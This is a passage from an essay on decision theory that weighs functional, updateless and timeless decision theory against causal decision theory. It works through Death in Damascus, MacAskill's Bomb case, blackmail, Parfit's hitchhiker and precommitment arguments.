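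The objection is stronger when the player knows every physical detail of the prediction process and still has to decide whether it counts as a model of her, because she then has no uncertainty to average over. A defender could say that dependence is a matter of degree, set by how reliably the prediction would have changed if her function had returned something else. But determining that reliability requires an account of impossible suppositions, which the theory lacks. MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" for this reason.

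### When do two machines run the same algorithm?

MacAskill also denies that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreigners use the sign to mean "negative", their calculator works out the sum and then flips its sign, but if they use it to mean "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In his view, there are only two physical processes and a choice about how to interpret them. He concludes that a player who faces a predictor should take one box under one interpretation of how the predictor works and both boxes under another.

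The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. Anyone who knows how the foreign machine is built can tell from one display what the other will show, whatever the minus sign means. Death could likewise keep his book in a code in which "Aleppo" stands for Damascus. The traveller would still learn from his own decision where Death will be, if he knew either the code or that Death goes to the city he predicts. The two results can depend on the same calculation, as a timeless traveller needs them to, without looking alike.

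MacAskill expects this kind of reply and thinks the problem would come back for any account of subjunctive dependence. On most theories of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its states can be matched up with the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in the matching, very many systems run very many algorithms. Some part of the US economy might match the traveller's decision function. If so, when he imagines his function returning "flee", he would also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with his choice.

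One could allow only matchings that the traveller could state before knowing either result. He can say in advance how Death's model corresponds to his own reasoning, but nobody could say which prices correspond to "flee", because one would have to build that matching from the prices afterwards. This restriction fits Yudkowsky's view that the central node in a timeless diagram represents something the reasoner doesn't yet know.

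It also has a drawback. Whether Death's prediction depends on the traveller's decision would no longer be just a fact about the two of them, because it would depend partly on what the traveller knows. Two travellers who faced the same Death and the same payoffs, but knew different things about how he predicts, could then draw different diagrams, and one could waver while the other stayed in Damascus.

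## Is it rational to stay where you expect Death to be?

Suppose these problems are solved and the traveller knows Death works out what people will decide. Timeless and updateless decision theory then both advise him to stay in Damascus. If he knows he will take this advice, he also knows that Death is in Damascus.

### The case for leaving

A causal decision theorist finds staying absurd, because the traveller agrees that he would be safe in Aleppo tomorrow and he is free to go there. Given what he believes, leaving is worth $999,000 and staying is worth nothing. His decision to stay is stable only because, whenever he considers leaving, he sets aside his belief that he would be safe in Aleppo.

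Yudkowsky imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box has no back, so a friend can see what is in it but can't signal to the player. Similarly, suppose the traveller has a friend who has read Death's book. If it names Damascus, she hopes he will leave, and if it names Aleppo, she hopes he will stay. Once he is sure that he will stay, he can infer that the book names Damascus and that she hopes he will leave. He stays anyway, even though she wants what is best for him and knows more than he does.

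The traveller who follows timeless decision theory can answer that he would meet Death whatever his decision function outputs. If he were someone who would act on his friend's hopes, she would have read a different entry in Death's appointment book and hoped for something else.

The causal theorist will say that the traveller controls where he goes, but not what Death wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, just as a function can return only one output. If that rules out control over the output, it also rules out control over the act. This shows that both theories require agents to imagine things that won't happen, but not that agents should imagine the same things under both. According to Schwarz, a causal agent who considers taking one box in Newcomb's problem imagines her decision function returning "one box". The traveller can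 likewise imagine that he decides on Aleppo and that Death has made a mistake. This is possible if Death merely has an excellent record, but if Death can't err, the traveller has to imagine something that the problem rules out.

In ordinary English, "if the man went to Aleppo, he would live" and "if he went to Aleppo, Death would be there" can both sound true, so usage doesn't settle the matter. Schwarz points out that if you ask what would happen if you took an empty box, the natural answer is that you would get an empty box. But he grants that when the predictor is very reliable, a second reading becomes available, on which the past would have been different too.

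The causal objection applies to both cities. If the traveller accepted it and decided on Aleppo, the same reasoning would show that he should have stayed in Damascus. Armendt and other defenders of CDT can accept this, but an argument against both options doesn't show that staying is the wrong one. A better test would be a case in which causal reasoning keeps recommending the same option after the agent has chosen it.

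### Bomb

William MacAskill gives such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict you again, so your choice can't affect how anyone treats you later.

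CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same. There would then be no bomb, and you would keep your $100. If your life is worth $1,000,000, a policy of taking Left even when you see the bomb costs you a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar on average, while a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left remains the better policy as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 predictions.

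MacAskill says staying violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows what state the world is in and what each act would get her should choose the act that gets her the most. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. He answers that people are certain of whatever belongs to their evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

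The principle counts against fleeing as much as against staying in Damascus. If Death predicts perfectly, a traveller who is certain that he will stay knows that Death will be in Damascus, so by the principle he should flee, and one who is certain that he will flee should stay for the same reason. Whichever he is certain he will do, he breaks the principle by doing it. In Bomb, you can obey the principle by taking Right, even when you know that you will take it. Bomb is therefore a much more serious problem for defenders than Death in Damascus is.

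The Bomb thought experiment is a bigger problem for UDT and FDT than for TDT. If a TDT agent counts only the worlds consistent with what she has seen, she burns in every world where she takes Left, so she takes Right.

One reader of MacAskill's essay noticed that the verdict also depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, your response to a bomb had no effect on the prediction, and an updateless agent takes Right. The difficulty arises only if the simulation saw a bomb too. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, removes the ambiguity by stating that the predictor asked what you would do on seeing the bomb. It still argues that you would want to have committed to Left.

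### How defenders answer

Defenders have returned to the case many times, for example in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). Abram Demski gives the main reply in his comments on MacAskill's essay. Someone who takes Left has made a bet that wins in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and complaining about the remaining case is like calling a good bet foolish after losing it. Demski adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a way of choosing by how well it does across that whole process. An editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* compares MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

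The comparisons leave out that you still have a choice in Bomb. The gambler has already placed his bet and the passenger is already in the air, but you haven't taken either box and can still pay $100 to survive.

The same editor gives a better example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 or lose $1, but you can refuse to pay if you lose. The predictor pays when you win only if it predicted that you would have paid when you lost. A policy of paying earns an average of 50 cents per bet. But once you have lost, you know what you would get from either choice, and under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep your dollar. Someone who always follows the principle therefore never collects any winnings.

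Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem illustrates the point with an ordinary person as the predictor. A man is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver who reads faces well will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her when they reach town. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs her $20 and the reward is $100. Once the man is safe in town, he knows everything relevant, and paying only makes him $100 poorer. But if he were the sort of person who wouldn't pay, the driver would have left him in the desert.

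Most people think the hitchhiker should pay, but gratitude and promise-keeping may be affecting their judgement. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), describes a case that involves neither. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if it expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later for no benefit. Under FDT, you should cut off the leg, provided that being awake is worth more to you than the leg. The hitchhiker case has the same structure, since in both you give something up for a benefit you already have. Anyone who rejects Guaranteed Payoffs because of the hitchhiker case has to explain why the leg case is different or accept that cutting off the leg is rational.

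Some defenders argue instead that if the simulation saw what you see, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, and that if you are, you lose nothing by choosing Left and save the real you $100. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can suppose the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't it. Besides, a selfish simulation would have no reason to save money for somebody else. The reader who asked what the simulation saw concedes a similar point about UDT. An updateless agent ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark which of several copies is "me". UDT therefore can't represent the preferences of someone who cares about herself but not about her copies, and many people probably have such preferences.

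*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, another reply from July 2026, treats Bomb as a form of extortion. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if she predicts that it will pay $100 to get them back. A company that never pays is almost never attacked, but it loses its data in the rare case where she wrongly predicts that it will pay. The essay treats this loss as part of following a good policy. According to the essay, critics judge the branch where the loss occurs while defenders judge the policy, and the word "rational" probably doesn't settle which is correct.

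### Good dispositions and rational acts

Schwarz thinks the word "rational" does settle the question. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, once. He says you should obviously pay. You might have avoided the threat by being someone who never pays, but you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. He accepts that a disposition to refuse can be useful, but denies that this makes refusing rational.

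A reader objected that FDT would pay such a small sum if the blackmailer were at all unreliable. This is true in many cases. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one in a million people who would refuse get a threat anyway. But Schwarz needs only one case where FDT recommends refusing and refusing looks foolish, and there is one if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

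His case Procreation is meant to show that FDT can even be a bad disposition to have. In it, a man who follows FDT has children because his father probably followed FDT too. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to the man, a life with children 10, and never existing 0. He thinks that if FDT had advised against children, he would have had only a 5% chance of being born. Not having children is then worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 under FDT, so he has them and gets 10. An agent in his position who follows causal decision theory has no children and gets 100.

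One reader replied in 2022 that the two men face different problems, because the causal agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the functional agent chooses between a bad life and probably no life at all. This is how the choice looks to someone who already accepts FDT. A causal theorist thinks that both men exist and can have the life worth 100, but only one of them takes it. The reply gives her no reason to change her mind, though it does show why comparing the men's happiness can't settle the dispute.

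MacAskill draws Schwarz's distinction more generally. A theory can say what makes an act right, or it can describe a good procedure for deciding, and the two may differ. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out early. MacAskill suggests judging acts, characters and rules separately by their causal effects. One could then hold that a person should be the sort who refuses blackmail, but that giving in is the right act once the threat has come.

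Schwarz adds that a designer can get many of the benefits of FDT by changing what a causal agent wants. For example, a causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. This remedy works badly for the traveller. If he is sure that Death is in Damascus, leaving is worth $999,000 more to him than staying. To make staying the better act wherever Death is, a designer would have to make him value a last night at home more than his life.

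Academic philosophers mostly side with Schwarz. Bentham's Bulldog says that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, not even Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*. One person who has published in the field, and who wrote *Pragmatic FDT*, replied that they were an exception. The near-consensus is some evidence against FDT as a theory of rational acts. It is weaker evidence about which disposition is best, since many of the same philosophers agree that it is good to be disposed to refuse blackmail.

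### Does the richer agent choose better?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the distinction. They argue that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that you hoped your daughter would never learn, because people who follow it get less of what they want. For them, the main reason to accept FDT is that it gets agents more utility.

Which agents do better depends on which agents one compares. In one blackmail case, publication costs the victim $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1,000. In one version of the case, she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse to pay.

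| Whom we compare | Average loss if they would pay | Average loss if they would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who have received the threat | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone the blackmailer considers | $1,000 | $900 |

Schwarz prefers the first comparison, which ignores how people came to face the problem, though he admits that he can't prove it is the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares need the second, and they can't simply appeal to whoever does best on average, because that standard would sometimes favour EDT. In the smoking lesion case, for example, people who avoid smoking are healthier on average, although avoiding it doesn't improve their health.

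Causal decision theorists usually answer the argument from wealth by saying that some problems reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such problems exist. A predictor could give money to everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but this would not make "alphabetical decision theory" correct. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem that pays people for following a particular theory is therefore unfair. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor cares only about which boxes people take, not how they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

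Defenders of functional decision theory can't yet define precisely what makes a decision problem fair. Suppose someone carries a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows the theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while others may escape. The punishment depends only on what people do, but it seems unfair to her. Death plays a similar game, since a traveller dies if he goes where Death's model of him goes. Death's game looks fair because he models each traveller individually, so everybody has the same handicap.

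Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem assumes what it should prove. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends on what is already in the box as well as on what the agent does, and that the agent can't control the contents. The problem is then unfair unless "depends on" has the broader sense that FDT gives it.

The exchange continued in 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog proposed a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and argued that this is no less fair than Newcomb's problem itself. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that every such case has a mirror image, in which another predictor pays the people who would take one box. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and only the fair problems can be used to compare the theories. This reply handles the invented predictors quite well, but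 it doesn't answer Schwarz, because somebody still has to decide whether Newcomb's problem is one of the fair cases or one of those that cancel. A comment below the essay makes this objection, arguing that the predictor punishes people for choosing the more useful act.

### The score in Damascus

Death in Damascus is weak evidence for either side of this argument. If Death predicts perfectly, everyone dies, and those who stay are $1,000 better off. A causal traveller who reaches the balance point and picks at random loses about $500 on average compared with someone who always stays, and loses nothing if he happens to pick Damascus. The coin and the survival ticket are much better evidence that causal reasoning leaves people worse off.

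Suppose 5,000 travellers stay, 5,000 flee, and Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. About 100 travellers survive, and both sides of the debate can cite them as evidence.

| Entry in Death's book | Travellers who stay | Travellers who flee |
|---|---|---|
| "Damascus" | 4,950 die, with $0 each | 50 live, with $999,000 each |
| "Aleppo" | 50 live, with $1,000,000 each | 4,950 die, with −$1,000 each |
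| Average payoff | $10,000 | $9,000 |

A timeless traveller compares the averages in the bottom row and stays. A causal theorist compares only people with the same entry, since travellers can't change their entries. In the first row, those who fled did far better, while in the second, those who stayed did far better. She can accept the averages and still say that the 4,950 who died in Damascus each gave up $999,000 by not leaving. The figures can't show which comparison a traveller should make.

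### Promises made before the prediction

Precommitment is another argument for staying, since even a traveller who follows causal decision theory would have promised to stay if asked before Death made his prediction. Yudkowsky argues that if the outcome doesn't depend on when an agent decides, she is inconsistent if she would bind herself to one act in advance but prefers another when the time comes. Death will find a man who stays in Damascus whether he decided to stay last year or this morning, and either way the man keeps his $1,000.

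The causal theorist replies that the early promise would have affected Death's entry, but a decision this morning can't affect it, so it is consistent to treat them differently.

Yudkowsky answers with an example, Newcomb's Soda. People in a trial drink one of two sodas, chosen at random. The first gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second for vanilla. Those who drank the first soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of earlier participants, 90% of those who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When choosing an ice cream, an evidential agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, she would have committed to eating vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get.

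She could defend herself by saying that the same choice carries different *news* at different times. Causal theorists are unlikely to accept this excuse, since the ice cream doesn't affect which soda she drank. Yudkowsky thinks they should then give up their own excuse, that the same choice has different *effects* at different times. The parallel is good, but causal theorists can resist it because they already believe that effects matter to a choice and news does not, so they never thought the two excuses were equally good.

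*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to avoid this argument. It proposes that people resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who keeps this resolution acts as FDT recommends, but she does so out of loyalty to her earlier self and doesn't have to believe that burning to death in Bomb is rational. Decision theory would still cover which choices are rational, and a new subject, "commitment theory", would cover when to bind oneself to an irrational one.

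Schwarz and MacAskill could largely accept the advice in this form, but it is also weaker, because a causal agent has a reason to make the resolution only if the prediction hasn't been made yet. If the traveller first hears of the idea on the day he meets Death, resolving to stay can't affect the entry, which is already weeks old. The author recognises this limit but thinks it hardly matters in real life, because nobody has been predicting people accurately enough. It does matter in Death in Damascus, where somebody has been making accurate predictions.

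It is also unclear how a resolution binds anyone. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* says that people who promise themselves they will wash the dishes tomorrow still have to decide tomorrow whether to do it. The essay on commitment treats this as a psychological question and points out that deciding at night to get up early does sometimes get people out of bed.

### Acting on old probabilities

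Updateless decision theory builds the commitment into how an agent chooses, so she doesn't need to make it beforehand. The drawback is that she has to act on probabilities she may no longer hold.

MacAskill illustrates the worry with sandwiches. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado to hummus, but then you tasted both and found you prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice according to your old beliefs, yet you should obviously have hummus. Demski replies that this misunderstands UDT. The policy with the highest value under the old beliefs is "taste both, then eat whichever you like", which gives you hummus. Demski is right, as Dai's urn example also shows.

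A case with a predictor is harder to answer. Suppose the traveller grew up with a family legend about a rich uncle who could foresee how his relatives would behave. If the legend was true, Death would never come for the traveller, and the uncle would leave him $1,000,000 provided he was the sort of man who would flee if Death warned him. The traveller once thought the legend had a 10% chance of being true, but he has since learned that there was no uncle. Death, who predicts perfectly, now warns him.

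Under the traveller's old probabilities, a policy of fleeing is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $99,100, and a policy of staying is worth $0. An updateless traveller who still uses those probabilities pays $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, where he dies, for the sake of an inheritance he knows does not exist. An agent who pays in counterfactual mugging can at least argue that the coin really might have landed the other way, but the traveller was simply wrong about the uncle.

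The traveller could avoid this problem by starting from better probabilities, such as the ones he held after he learned the truth about his uncle. But if he may move his starting point later whenever he learns something, he could also move it to after he reads the note in Bomb, and then he would take Right. The editor who described the coin bet says that an FDT agent should do well from the "natural" starting point. The description of a thought experiment usually supplies one, but a real person has no such description, and UDT doesn't tell her which of her past beliefs to use.

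### When both sides choose policies

Demski says that when only one player makes choices, UDT is clearly optimal by the agent's starting probabilities. He doesn't claim this for games with several players. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that a predictor who acts on what you *would* do is in effect another player, so many of the cases that seem to favour UDT are already games with more than one player.

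In extortion, for example, a company that never pays does well against a criminal who attacks only those she expects to pay. But the criminal can choose a policy too. If she attacks everyone regardless of what she predicts, refusing no longer prevents an attack, and even an updateless company does better to pay $100 than to lose its data. The criminal would therefore like to settle her policy without regard to the company's, and the company would like to do the same. If both succeed, she attacks, the company refuses, and both lose.

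The ultimatum game, which the essay also discusses, has the same difficulty. One player proposes how to divide $100, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Rejecting anything below $50 works well against a proposer who adapts to that policy, and never offering more than $10 works well against a responder who adapts to that one. If both players adopt these policies, they get nothing. Telling both to choose the best policy doesn't help, because each player's best policy depends on the other's.

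The traveller's problem becomes unstable again if he can predict Death as well as Death can predict him. He then does best to go wherever Death won't be, while Death does best to go wherever he will be, so no pair of definite choices suits them both. If each can randomise in a way the other can't predict, the only equilibrium is for the traveller to stay with probability one half and for Death to be in Damascus with probability 0.5005, the probability at which the causal traveller was indifferent. The timeless traveller can settle on Damascus in the original story because Death responds to his choice and he can't respond to Death's.
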